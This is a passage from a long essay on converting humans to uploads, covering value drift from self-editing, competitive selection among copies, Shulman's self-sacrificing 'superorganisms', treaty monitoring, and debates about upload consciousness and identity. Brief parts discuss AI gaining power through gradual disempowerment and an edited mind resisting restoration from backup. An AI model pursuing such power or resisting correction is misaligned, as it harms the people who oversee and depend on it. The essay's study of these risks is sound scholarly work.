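| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

A thousand edits is a plausible number. Someone who made one a day would reach it in under three years, or in ten days if they ran at a hundred times human speed.

The assumption of independence leaves out several things, not all of which make the risk worse. For example, harmful edits cluster if they share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the upload's method is sound and no edit does harm, and a 50% chance that it is flawed and each edit does harm with probability 0.002. The average risk per edit is still 0.001, but the chance of surviving 1,000 unchecked edits is now about 0.57 instead of 0.37. But everyone who used the flawed method would probably go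 wrong together, including whoever was responsible for noticing the problem.

Checks can fail for the same reason too. If two checks each caught nine in ten errors independently, the upload's values would survive 1,000 edits with probability 0.99. But if both checks miss the same subtle tenth of the errors, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.90. The upload also helps check the edits to its own mind. If one edit damages its judgement, it may approve later edits that it would once have rejected, and it could stop wanting to restore a backup.

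The calculation also treats values as either intact or lost, when they could wear away gradually. Suppose each edit reduces how much someone cares about strangers by 0.1%, too little for anyone to notice. After 1,000 edits, their concern would be down to 37% of its original level. If the changes were equally likely to go up or down, they would mostly cancel out, typically leaving a difference of only about 3%. The result therefore depends on whether edits push in a consistent direction, and edits people make to get ahead quite possibly would. Comparing each new version with the original person would catch more of this change than comparing it with the previous version, but the original might not be clever enough to judge what their successor had become.

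### Staying human or keeping pace

Uploads could avoid these dangers by not editing themselves, but then they would have trouble competing with AI. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) imagines uploads living among programs that must earn their memory and computing time. A human mind needs a body, or at least the illusion of one. He says people start to hallucinate after twelve hours in a tank that shuts out nearly all sensation. He estimates that a brain would take less than 10^15 bits of storage and that its simulated body and surroundings would take a thousand times more, so about 99.9% of the upload's storage would go on things an AI could do without. The upload would also need a program to turn everything it dealt with into familiar objects. For example, it might see an account as a pile of coins. Moravec compares the upload's clumsiness to that of a diver in heavy gear among performing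 dolphins.

The upload could economise by replacing its simulated body, and the parts of its mind that interpret the senses, with simpler programs that feel much the same. If that was not enough, it might buy programs from the AIs to replace some of its innermost ways of thinking. Each purchase could be sensible, yet Moravec concludes that the resulting mind, though perhaps wonderfully clear and wise, would not be human in any sense.

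People who kept their brains and attached computers to them would face a similar problem. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued that the electronic part could become so much more powerful than the brain that the combination would hardly differ from a pure AI. Kurzweil made the same argument. For example, if the electronic part started with 1% of the brain's capacity and doubled every year, it would overtake the brain in about seven years and be a thousand times more powerful after seventeen.

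Sotala and Valpola's exocortex might avoid this problem, because an extension built on the brain's own architecture might still be part of the same person after it became the larger part. They base this on how regions of the cortex seem to settle what a person attends to. When a region could represent several things, support from connected regions helps decide which one it represents. That representation then spreads until much of the cortex is dealing with the same object or event. If surgeons cut the connections between the two halves of a brain, each half has its own attention, so adding suitable connections ought to bring an artificial part into a single mind with the brain. The extension could then gradually take over what the brain knows.

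This is a reasonable answer to de Garis, because the size of the artificial part matters less if it has learned to be the same person. But an extension a thousand times larger than the brain would probably win most of these contests for attention, so the person's character would depend heavily on how well the extension had learned to be that person. Many human drives and emotions also rely on regions outside the cortex, which engineers would have to replace separately. Moravec's problem is harder to answer, because an extension that works like a brain would probably waste computing power, as an emulated brain does, and AI designed for computers could still overtake it.

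Cortese would avoid the race by having AI raise human intelligence each time before it improves itself. People would no longer fall behind, but they would still have to change at every round, so the calculation about edits would apply to them. Of these plans, only a lasting moratorium on more capable AI would let uploads stay as they were.

### Damage or moral growth

A change of values may not always be a failure. Few people now would want an upload to preserve the average moral opinions of 1800. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that earlier generations often had different values from later ones, and that it might not matter if a civilisation of uploads enjoyed very different things from us. They reserve the word "catastrophic" for outcomes such as losing nearly everything that has value in itself.

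Suber examines a hard case he calls "desire surfing". A mind wants A and edits itself to get it, but the edit has the side effect of making it want B. It then edits itself to get B and ends up wanting C. After enough steps, it may have become something its original self would have found vile. Forcing these changes on it would have been a terrible wrong, but it agreed to each step. Suber adds that many sensible adults have become people their younger selves would have deplored, and are happy about it.

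Consent is a weak test, however, because the earlier steps shape the mind that agrees to the later ones. In Suber's example, a machine operates on itself to cure its headaches, botches the operation and ends up with a compulsion to give itself more headaches. The machine's choice to operate doesn't make that change growth.

Yudkowsky suggested a better test when he discussed how a friendly AI should regard its future selves. The AI should accept a change in its goals that had a valid reason, and reject one that came from an accident of how its mind worked. By this test, someone who stops eating meat because of an argument about animal suffering has grown, but someone who stops caring about animals because of a memory upgrade has been damaged, even if they feel just as sure they are right. The test is often hard to apply, because a cleverer mind will find new arguments persuasive, and it may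 be unclear whether the arguments are better or the upgrade has made the mind easier to persuade.

Even genuine growth might not be safe for other people. An upload running at a hundred times human speed could experience a century of careful reflection in one year and conclude, without making any mistake it could detect, that beings who think as slowly as biological humans hardly matter. Its old friends would have only that year to notice the change and argue with it.

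## What would competition do to a population of converted humans?

Even if every converted person started out decent and never edited their own mind, the population could still change, because some people would copy themselves far more often than others. After enough rounds of copying, most minds would descend from the few people with the strongest reasons to multiply, who might care about very different things from the average person who converted.

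In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out how ordinary buying and selling could lead to this. He assumed uploads would arrive before human-level AI, which now looks wrong. But his reasoning would still apply if the world converted everyone and kept a moratorium on other AI, because human minds would then do most of the skilled work.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson gives the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy may start with nothing but a debt for her hardware. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy can repay the loan and still have a life worth living. The copy needs no childhood or law school, so she can start work immediately.

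The same reasoning applies to the second copy and the thousandth. Each copy pushes legal fees down a little, and the copying stops only when fees reach the lowest income the lawyer would accept. Other lawyers may hate copying themselves, but they have to match her fees or find other work. If another profession pays better, some of her copies can borrow money to train for it. Eventually there are more contract lawyers than before, and a large share of them are copies of her. A few people like her are enough to start this process, and nobody has to do anything wrong. In his later book *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes employers who train one upload for a job and copy that worker a million times, in an economy that might double every few weeks.

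Falling wages would also change what the population valued. Few talented people today would work for a bare living, but Hanson expected the descendants of those few to become the majority, because they would keep copying themselves after everyone else had stopped. Lenders would speed this up by favoring them as the borrowers most likely to repay. He did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because a family of copies that spent everything on more copies would eventually lose to one that also paid for training and rest. But leisure would survive only where it raised earnings enough to cover its cost. Few people would raise children, since an adult copy can work at once.

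Converting everyone at about the same time would at least avoid one source of inequality. Hanson thought that if only a few dozen people uploaded at first, billions of their copies might fill almost every job before anyone else had a chance, because the copies would have the most experience and a proven record.

### How quickly a small advantage adds up

Suppose a type of mind starts as a fraction p of the population and multiplies 1 + s times as fast as the rest in each generation. After n generations, the ratio of that type to everyone else is

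p/(1 − p) × (1 + s)ⁿ.

The type becomes the majority when this ratio passes 1, which takes

n = ln((1 − p)/p) / ln(1 + s)

generations. If it starts at one in a million and multiplies 1% faster, n is 13.8/0.00995, or about 1,390. A generation here is the time between one round of copying and the next, so the number of years depends on how often people copy themselves.

| Advantage per generation | Generations to a majority | Copying once a week | Copying once a month | Human generations of 25 years |
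|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13,800 | 265 years | 1,150 years | 346,000 years |
| 1% | 1,390 | 27 years | 116 years | 35,000 years |
| 10% | 145 | 2.8 years | 12 years | 3,600 years |

Starting from very small numbers makes surprisingly little difference. A type with a 1% advantage that began as one person among 8.2 billion would need about 2,290 generations instead of 1,390.

The last column shows why this kind of selection has not mattered much in recent history. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century. A group like that could in principle come to dominate humanity, but the world changes faster than it can spread. Uploads might multiply fast enough for evolution to catch up with those changes.

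The calculation assumes that the advantage lasts and that each copy inherits whatever caused it. Copies would probably inherit values much more reliably than children do, since they start with all the original's convictions. But Hanson notes that identical twins who live together differ more than twins reared apart, so someone with a million copies might try hard to be unlike them. That would slow the spread of any one set of values, but it would also increase the variation that selection acts on.

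### Minds that accept deletion

Minds that accepted their own deletion could have an advantage much larger than 1%. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

A superorganism could make much more use of saved, rested copies than an ordinary upload could. It could start a copy for every short job, delete it when the job was done and give the hardware to the next one. A worker who wanted to go on living would try to escape deletion. Shulman thought this use of copies might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than about an hour. If the extra output let superorganisms multiply twice as fast as everyone else, they would grow from one in a million of the population to a majority in 20 generations.

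Superorganisms could also improve their members by trial and error. They could teach thousands of copies of one member in different ways, use the best student as the template for the next round and delete the rest. They could test changes that mimic drugs or brain surgery. Shulman expected most of these changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, so the method depends on members who will accept deletion when an experiment fails.

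Similar techniques would produce loyal staff. The group would save a member's state, then put copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations while examining the running software for signs of disloyalty. If the copies passed, the group could start any number of workers from the saved state, all with the same motives. It would prevent value drift by deleting each worker before experience could change their values, then starting another. But the staff would have to learn about new events and methods, so the group would need to update the saved state now and then, and each update could let some of the drift back in.

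Shulman thought some people today might be willing to live like this. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who believed this might think losing a day's memories to deletion was no worse than forgetting a drunken night out. Others might accept death for a cause, as soldiers do. Competition would favour people who held such beliefs, even if the beliefs about survival were false.

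Superorganisms might also be hard to deter from war. Shulman imagines two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of people who each want to survive. Either could destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. For each person in the second power, attacking would mean a 90% chance of death. The superorganisms could replace their losses as they built new hardware, and if their numbers doubled every month, they would recover in a little over three months. They might still hold back if a third power could attack while they were weak.

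### Outsourced and merged minds

Competition could also break up individual minds. Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagined uploads that outsource their abilities one at a time. An upload doesn't need to be good at arithmetic if it can rent a module, a specialised program that does arithmetic better and more cheaply. The same might be true of language, and eventually of deciding how to live, which a module could do by reading the upload's goals and managing its affairs. People who preferred to do their own thinking, like hobbyists who grow their own vegetables, would struggle to compete. If the modules were not conscious, the result could be a rich and busy economy with no conscious beings in it.

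Modules would probably be cheaper than the equivalent parts of a human mind, but whether unconscious programs could do everything a person does is much less certain. A moratorium on other AI might also stop the process, because a module that can run someone's life is a capable AI. But somebody would have to decide how capable a tool could become before the moratorium applied.

Minds might also merge. Sotala and Valpola, who proposed the exocortex, thought that artificial connections could join two brains closely enough to make one mind. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans work in groups because nobody can build a bigger human and the connection between two people is too narrow to share memories. Uploads might escape both limits, so a firm of ten separate people could lose business to one merged mind that spends no time coordinating. According to *3. Uploading*, copies that had diverged for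 minutes to months could almost certainly merge. That seems too confident when nobody has made an upload, and merging strangers would be even harder.

If merging did work, it could remove the variety that lets a population notice and correct its members' mistakes. If everyone merged in pairs, and the resulting minds kept merging in pairs, 8.2 billion people would become a single mind after 33 rounds. That mind might be kind, but nobody else would be left to point out its mistakes.

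### Stolen hardware and stolen people

Uploads would depend on computer security in a way that nobody does now. Someone who took over an upload's computer could stop that person from thinking. A thief could also copy the upload and run the copies elsewhere. Hanson warned that a person who lost even one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into working as slaves, and that the torture need not leave any physical evidence. He expected uploads to want skulls that would self-destruct if anyone broke in, and to avoid travelling as data without strong encryption.

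Theft would also affect which minds multiplied. Pirates would prefer to copy people who were skilled and easy to control, and would not need their consent, so the most common type of mind could come from someone who had refused to make any copies.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processing time, but is more likely to destabilise international politics if processing time is easy to steal. Publishing research methods openly would make emulation safer if the computers were secure, but might make it more dangerous if they were not. They tentatively favoured openness.

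They also thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Hanson made a similar argument against delay. This is a problem for any plan to hold back other AI for decades while preparing to convert people. Unless the moratorium also slowed the improvement of computers, the first uploads would arrive when there was already enough hardware to copy them very quickly.

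### One bad card in the deck

Even if selection changed nothing, the worst member of a population of very powerful minds might destroy the rest. In 2001 Yudkowsky imagined a series of superintelligences, each running its own community. Most are good, and a few are selfish but keep to themselves. If the series continues long enough, one will be an aggressor, and it will take everything in the solar system that another superintelligence is not already defending.

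He was writing about AI, but the argument also applies to upgraded people. Suppose that each of 8.2 billion people independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of becoming such an aggressor. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(8.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 1 − e^(−8.2) ≈ 0.9997,

and the expected number is about eight. One in a billion is a very generous assumption, given that *3. Uploading* puts the share of psychopaths and sociopaths at a few percent. For a 99% chance of having no aggressors, the risk per person would have to be about one in 800 billion.

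However, people's tendencies might not be independent. If nearly everyone were a copy of one of 1,000 originals and shared that person's tendencies, the chance of any aggression would fall to about one in a million. But if there were an aggressor, it would have roughly eight million copies.

The argument also depends on whether attack is easier than defence. Yudkowsky thought either could be easier at the limits of technology, and that perfect defences would create an even worse problem. Somebody could create trillions of minds behind those defences and torture them, and nobody outside could stop it.

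The card-deck argument leaves out a third possibility, that a community can defend itself against any one attacker, while no single member can hold out against everyone else acting together. Human societies mostly work like this, since a murderer can kill a neighbour but cannot defeat the police. Uploads could live the same way as long as none became too powerful for the rest to restrain. They would also have to protect their hardware. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that if uploads lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson's book proposes, a few large bombs could kill nearly all of them. Distant backups would help, although each one is another copy that somebody could steal.

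### Shares, votes and limits on copying

Yudkowsky's plan to give each original person a fixed share of the solar system would limit how far anyone could multiply. Someone whose share could support 1,000 minds could double about ten times and would then have to buy more resources or stop. The plan would also protect the contract lawyer's rivals, because someone who owns enough hardware and energy to live on does not need a wage.

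For this to work, courts would have to enforce the shares, and people would need some protection against selling or gambling away the shares they needed to survive. The protected minimum would have to cover running speed as well as survival. A Gizmodo report on Sandberg's views raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to live in real time. An upload that could afford to run at only a hundredth of normal speed would be alive but would miss most of what happened around it.

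Yudkowsky also suggested that new computing power might become so plentiful that even the fastest copier could not use it up. That could be true for a while, but a population that keeps growing exponentially would eventually outgrow the space within reach, whose volume grows at most with the cube of time because nothing travels faster than light. Shulman describes how rival colonists racing for new resources could end up using almost everything they reach to get to the next place faster, leaving little for lives worth living.

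Votes need a rule as well, because if every mind had one vote, anybody could win an election by making enough copies. *3. Uploading* proposes one vote for each original person, shared among that person's copies. Officials would need a reliable register of who descends from whom, and would have to decide what happens when two voters merge. Each member of a million-copy family would have only a millionth of a vote, even if such families did most of the world's work. The rule could therefore create billions of very discontented people who know how to cause massive damage, and the post's author argues in a reply to a comment that an advanced society cannot tolerate even a small number of such people.

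Governments could limit copying directly. Hanson expected people to evade a ban by copying in secret or moving to another country, so he preferred to tax copies and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. He noted that, if each copy is counted separately, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. *3. Uploading* suggests that people who want to copy themselves or run faster could accept less mental privacy or closer supervision in return.

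Any strict limit would probably have to apply worldwide. Shulman warned that a country with superorganisms could quickly gain an overwhelming economic and military lead over countries without them. For example, if two countries' economies started at the same size and one doubled every month while the other stood still, the first would be 4,096 times as large as the second after a year.

The rules would also have to survive the changes in wealth that copying produced. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over those roles, institutions could drift away from what people want without any AI seizing power, because wealth can buy influence over laws and culture. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) made the related point that AI would become ever harder to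 replace as people relied on it more.

The concern that AI could leave people with little political power also applies to the most-copied uploads. If a few families of copies did nearly all the work and paid nearly all the taxes, a government would have little practical reason to protect someone who had never made a copy. That person might then keep their fixed share and full vote only as long as the largest families allowed it.

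### Who would enforce the rules

Uploaded people could police one another, as people do now. Yudkowsky explained that groups of humans are often more trustworthy than individuals because people see through other people's excuses more easily than their own, and because the members of a group have fewer selfish aims in common. Both would hold for a varied population of uploads. But copies of the same person would police each other poorly, since they would tend to make the same excuses and want the same things.

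Shulman proposed a way for superorganisms that distrust each other to monitor a treaty together. Each inspection team would include a copy from every side and would run inside a program whose code anyone could read. The team would test everybody in a territory for breaches of the treaty, and any member could raise the alarm without the others' agreement. Messages to the outside would be short and public, to prevent secret codes. The inspectors would regularly revert to an earlier saved state, so they could not take military secrets home.

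Screening everyone's mind for aggression would require extremely secure computers and leave people very little privacy. If aggressors were rare, even an excellent test would mostly accuse innocent people. If eight of the 8.2 billion people were aggressors, and the test wrongly accused one innocent person in a million, it would make about 8,200 false accusations, or roughly a thousand for each real aggressor. The inspectors would need a fair way to tell the aggressors from the falsely accused, and would have to decide what to do with someone who had the mind of an aggressor but had not yet done anything.

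If inspection teams covered the whole world, they would amount to a singleton. Shulman thought superorganisms would make a singleton easier to form because they could supply a loyal officer for every resident. Such a force could end ruinous competition and uphold a liberal constitution, or make a dictatorship permanent. He therefore wanted people to select, test and educate the first emulations carefully, so that whatever authority emerged would start from benevolent values. Converting everyone would make it harder to be selective, though a government could still choose whose copies joined the police.

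Yudkowsky's Sysop would do the same job less visibly. People could do whatever they liked with the matter they owned, but a command to turn it into, say, a laser aimed at somebody's house would fail. Yudkowsky said he would no longer have a reason to expect a Sysop if someone showed that the aggressor and the torturer were not real problems, or that a Sysop would not help. *3. Uploading* goes further and calls for a legal system run by AI at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload, so people would again have to learn how to align AI first.

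### Hanson's defence

Hanson thought almost everyone could gain from a world of copies without such heavy policing. Wages would fall, but total wealth would rise, so people who owned a little of everything, including shares in the firms that lent money to uploads, could stop working and still grow richer. People who refused to copy themselves would become a smaller share of the population but could live comfortably for a very long time. Those who copied themselves many times would be poorer, but they would have chosen this, as parents choose to have children instead of keeping their money.

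He also expected peace if uploads were free to live, work and trade with everyone else. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because another group might be attacked next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart. This is a good argument against segregating uploads or treating them as property. It is less convincing if large differences in speed have already ended many friendships between groups.

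Critics have also doubted the economics. A review of Hanson's book in Econlib (2016) accepts emulation for the sake of argument but complains that he does not reason rigorously from it. Scientific American finds it too optimistic to expect biological people to live on their investments, since much cleverer uploads should be able to find a way to take all of that income. If everyone had converted, uploads who chose not to copy or enhance themselves could lose their income in the same way. Hanson's defence therefore relies on property rights that hold even when the owners are weak, which the fixed shares and the police were supposed to provide.

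Uploads who were copied many times might be content with very little. Hanson expected most uploads to value life even when it was hard or short, and people in poor societies have often found their lives worth living. But it would be hard to know how much weight to give the uploads' own opinion. The contract lawyer's copies might sincerely say they were glad to exist, but people who found such a life unbearable would have stopped making copies long before.

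## Would the people converted survive, and would they be conscious?

The contract lawyer's copies could be glad to exist only if they were conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be them, as there is something it is like to taste coffee or have a headache. An upload might not be conscious, or it might be conscious but be a new person with the memories of the one who was scanned. Either outcome would be a kind of death for the person deciding whether to convert, but the arguments about the two are quite different.

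### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalism is the view that a mind depends on how its parts are organised and interact, whatever they are made of. If it is right, an accurate upload would almost certainly be conscious. Biological theories hold that only living things can be conscious. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He grants that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but the same is true of neurons, and he sees no difference in principle that would let only one of them do so.

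In his main argument, Chalmers supposes that engineers carry out gradual replacement perfectly, so that each chip responds to every signal exactly as the old neuron did. The remaining neurons go on receiving the same signals, so the person behaves just as they would have without the chips. If they said they were conscious at the start, they will still say so when no neurons are left. Chalmers considers three things that could have happened to their experience during the replacement.

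1. It vanished at a single step. The engineers could then divide that step into smaller ones and try again. Either experience fades across the smaller steps, or all of it depends on one neuron or part of a neuron, which is very hard to believe.
2. It faded gradually. Halfway through, the person might see only in black and white while describing colours as well as ever and believing that nothing had changed. They would be completely out of touch with their own experience, although their mind was working normally.
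3. It stayed throughout. Chalmers thinks this is by far the most plausible, so he expects the finished upload to be conscious.

He concludes that consciousness depends only on a system's pattern of causes and effects. Some properties, such as wetness, depend on more than that, so a simulated rainstorm is not wet. But a simulated computer is a computer, because computing depends only on the pattern. Much of the dispute about uploads is over whether consciousness is more like wetness or computing.

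The argument assumes that neurons can be replaced perfectly, which would be impossible if they did something no computer can calculate. It also doesn't apply to programs trained on diaries or interviews, because they copy what a person says but not the organisation that produced it.

### Living bodies and physical wiring

The philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with an English rule book for answering questions in Chinese. People outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but Searle is only matching shapes and doesn't understand any Chinese. He concluded that a computer running a program understands nothing either, even if the program emulates a brain. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* explains that the argument was new because readers imagine carrying out the program themselves, whereas earlier arguments had them watch a system from outside. A common reply is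 that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole may understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese although no single neuron in their brain does.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has a more specific reason for doubt, which he calls biological naturalism. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises his view that consciousness exists to regulate a fragile body that has to keep itself alive. *only what is alive can be conscious* argues that because living cells constantly rebuild themselves, it is difficult, and probably impossible, to separate what a brain does from what it is. People designed computers so that the same software could run on different machines, but evolution had no reason to make minds portable. An emulation could include a simulated metabolism, but on this view that might not make it conscious, because a simulated metabolism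 doesn't keep a real body alive.

Other scientists think the difference lies in how brains compute. Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argue that the brain's large-scale activity cannot be separated from its chemistry and use of energy, while engineers design digital computers so that each level works regardless of the details of the one below. On Milinkovic and Aru's view, a machine that computed the way the brain does might be conscious even if it were not made of living tissue. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats even Seth's view as related to functionalism, because the causal powers he cares about might exist in another material. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) proposes using biology as a guide to which kinds of information processing matter for consciousness.

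This concedes little about emulation, since plans for it mostly involve ordinary digital chips, the hardware these critics doubt. But the critics still have to explain why the features they point to should produce experience. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that this link remains somewhat implicit, and without it the features could be facts about brains that have nothing to do with consciousness.

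Integrated information theory measures consciousness by a number, Φ, which depends on how strongly a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole. Two systems can go through the same states and give the same outputs but have different values of Φ. In a worked example from *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), an ordinary computer simulates a small, highly integrated system, but the computer's own causal structure is nothing like that system's. If the theory is right, an upload on such a computer might have little or no consciousness, however accurate it was.

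The theory also suggests that the outcome of Chalmers's replacement could depend on how the new parts are physically connected. Chips in the neurons' places, with the same physical connections, might keep the person conscious, but devices that sent the processing to a distant computer by radio might not, even though the person behaved identically. Supporters of the theory would then have to accept that someone's experience could fade without the person noticing, which Chalmers finds incredible. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), he has also asked them why ordinary computers should not be conscious if the theory examines a system at every level of description and keeps the level where Φ is largest.

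Functionalism seems the most likely of these theories to be right about an emulation that closely copies the brain's internal workings, but none of them has enough evidence to justify much confidence.

### Why asking the upload settles little

Asking uploads whether they are conscious would not settle the question. An accurate emulation reproduces whatever process leads a person to say that they are conscious, so it will say so whether or not it is. It need not be lying, because it would not detect that anything was missing. Kurzweil expects nonbiological minds to make people laugh and cry, and to get angry with anyone who doubts that they are conscious, but Agar (2011) replies in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* that Searle would expect the same behavior.

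Bayes's rule makes the point precisely. If C means that the upload is conscious and R means that it reports being conscious, then

P(C | R) / P(not C | R) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(R | C) / P(R | not C)].

For a perfect emulation, both probabilities in the last bracket are 1, so the report should not change anyone's confidence. Someone who was 80% confident beforehand should stay 80% confident, even if a billion uploads give the same answer.

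The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed two better tests. The first, designed with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner, is a set of questions for an AI that its developers have kept from learning about neuroscience or human consciousness. One question might be whether it can imagine existing after its parts are destroyed. If the AI understands such ideas without having learned them from people, that is some evidence that it has experiences. But the test wouldn't work on an upload, because it would remember a lifetime of talking about feelings, dreams and death.

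The other test, also described in Schneider's *The Future of the Mind* (2019), is to put chips into the parts of a living brain that support consciousness and see whether the patient notices a loss. Agar doubts this would work. He compares the patient to someone with Alzheimer's disease whose electronic assistant supplies every name they forget. If the assistant were inside their head and never failed, they might not know how much of their mind had gone. The surgeons could put the original tissue back and ask what the experience had been like, but the chip would have left the same memories as the neurons would have. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) reports a similar conclusion by the philosopher Ned Block, who argues that introspection cannot reveal whether consciousness depends on the brain's computations or on the "meat" that performs them.

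Uploads that are conscious at human speed might also lose consciousness when sped up to keep pace with AI. Agar notes that the brain's fastest work, such as calculating where to put a hand to catch a ball, is unconscious, and he wonders whether all thought above a certain speed must be. A functionalist would probably answer that speeding up every part equally leaves the mind's organisation, and therefore its consciousness, unchanged.

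Chalmers predicts that partial uploads would convince nearly everyone that uploads are conscious. Once people had friends and relatives with artificial brain parts, doubting that they were conscious would seem like doubting that members of another ethnic group were. He is probably right, and it would be safer to treat uploads as conscious than to risk abusing them. But the public could then become nearly certain without any new evidence, just as governments were deciding whether to convert everyone else.

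### Which Dave is Dave?

Even knowing that an upload was conscious would not settle whether it was the same person as the original. A person's perfect twin would have the same organisation and the same kind of experiences, but if that person died, the twin's survival would not save them.

Chalmers imagines a harmless scan of himself that produces DigiDave, while the biological BioDave walks out of the laboratory. BioDave still seems to be Dave, with Dave's house and friends, which suggests that DigiDave is someone else. If so, it is hard to see why killing BioDave during the scan would turn DigiDave into Dave. This argument implies that destructive scanning kills people.

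Chalmers also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. In it, engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. No single replacement seems enough to end his life, so he should still be there at the end. Doing this over hours or minutes doesn't seem different in principle, and instant replacement is the limit of speeding it up. Chalmers finds both arguments strong. He leans towards optimism and would happily undergo gradual replacement, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan.

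Even if every upload is conscious, whether the original person survives depends on the theory of personal identity. On the biological view, a person lasts as long as their living brain or body does. On the psychological view, they last as long as their memories, character and plans continue in the right way. On closest-continuer theories, the original person is whichever later being is most closely related to them. Derek Parfit argued that survival in the sense that matters does not require being one and the same person. For example, if surgeons put the two halves of someone's brain into two bodies, both resulting people could continue the original's life, even though they would be two different people.

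| View | Destructive scan | Scan that leaves the original alive | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | The person dies | The original lives on and the upload is someone new | The person dies |
| Psychological | The person survives | Both have a claim to be the person | The person survives |
| Closest continuer | The person survives as the upload | The person survives as the original | The person survives |
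| Parfit | What matters continues | What matters continues in both | What matters continues |

Clas Weber defends the view that people could survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying. He was answering Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who think people would survive either both or neither. They imagine a series of replacements, each faster than the last. The first replaces 1,000 neurons a second and takes about 1,000 days, and the last replaces every neuron at once. They see no point in the series where people would suddenly stop surviving, and they find it equally implausible that survival would decrease gradually as the replacements get faster.

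In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber approaches survival through ordinary objects. A car survives if mechanics replace its parts over several years, but if they discard every part on the same day and build the same model from new ones, the owner gets a new car. Weber argues that speed matters because a lasting object causes its own later states. During gradual replacement, the remaining old parts help cause those states while the object takes in new parts. When everything changes at once, little or nothing of the object remains to do this. For the same reason, someone who reassembled a crumbled Michelangelo statue would only have made a replica.

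Weber gives a good reason to prefer gradual replacement, though it holds only if people persist through time in roughly the way cars and statues do. However, Sandberg and Bostrom thought engineers were unlikely to achieve this method first, and it would be slow. If governments converted everyone over 20 years, replacing 1,000 neurons a second in each person, more than a billion people would be partway through the procedure at any time.

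### Schneider on merging with AI

Schneider told Nautilus that an upload would be neither conscious nor the original person, and that uploading would therefore be "suicide". In *The Future of the Mind*, she is more cautious about consciousness and prefers to wait and see whether machines can have it, but her argument that an upload would not be the original person does not depend on the answer.

Schneider argues against patternism, the view that a person is the pattern of computation in their brain and survives wherever the pattern does. In an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, published in Nautilus, she discusses the novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer him into an android. The scan works, but Jake climbs out of the scanner with his tumour and realises that somebody else has got the healthy body. The two have the same pattern,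 and only one can be Jake, so having the pattern cannot be enough to make someone Jake.

Schneider suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. Jake does this when he walks out of the laboratory. The android does not, because Jake would have to jump from one place to another to become it. If patternists accept this extra condition, they must conclude that a person uploaded by scanning is replaced and does not survive.

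Followers of Parfit would deny that only one body can continue Jake's life, and would say that it continues in both. But that would be little comfort to the Jake with the tumour. Schneider's condition also seems less damaging to gradual replacement inside the skull, where there is no jump, but she has other worries about gradual change. In *Scientific American*'s "Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?", she imagines a shop selling "Merge", a package that moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Enough enhancements might end the customer's life even if each was medically safe, and nobody could say which one had ended it. Chalmers thinks people could survive even a complete redesign of their minds if every stage were continuous enough with the one before. Schneider's argument therefore makes a strong case against scanning, but shows only that gradual merging might be fatal.

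### What philosophers think

A 2009 survey by PhilPapers, a philosophy database, asked philosophers whether a person destroyed and rebuilt by a teletransporter would survive or die. Chalmers reports that 67% of those who held the psychological view of identity chose survival and 22% chose death, while 12% of those who held the biological view chose survival and 70% chose death.

When the organisers repeated the survey in 2020, they added a question about replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation. About 1,000 philosophers answered it.

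| Question in 2020 | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the brain with a digital emulation | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Teletransporter using new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |

More philosophers expected death from uploading than from the teletransporter, so some of them probably worried about the change of material as well as the copying. But 39% accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious and only 27% rejected it, which suggests that many of those who answered "death" doubted that the upload would be the same person. The question did not specify whether the replacement would be gradual, and only 23% of the invited philosophers completed the survey. Philosophers can also be wrong, but only about a third of those who chose survival or death chose survival, so 80% confidence that conversion preserves people is generous.

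### Agar's wager

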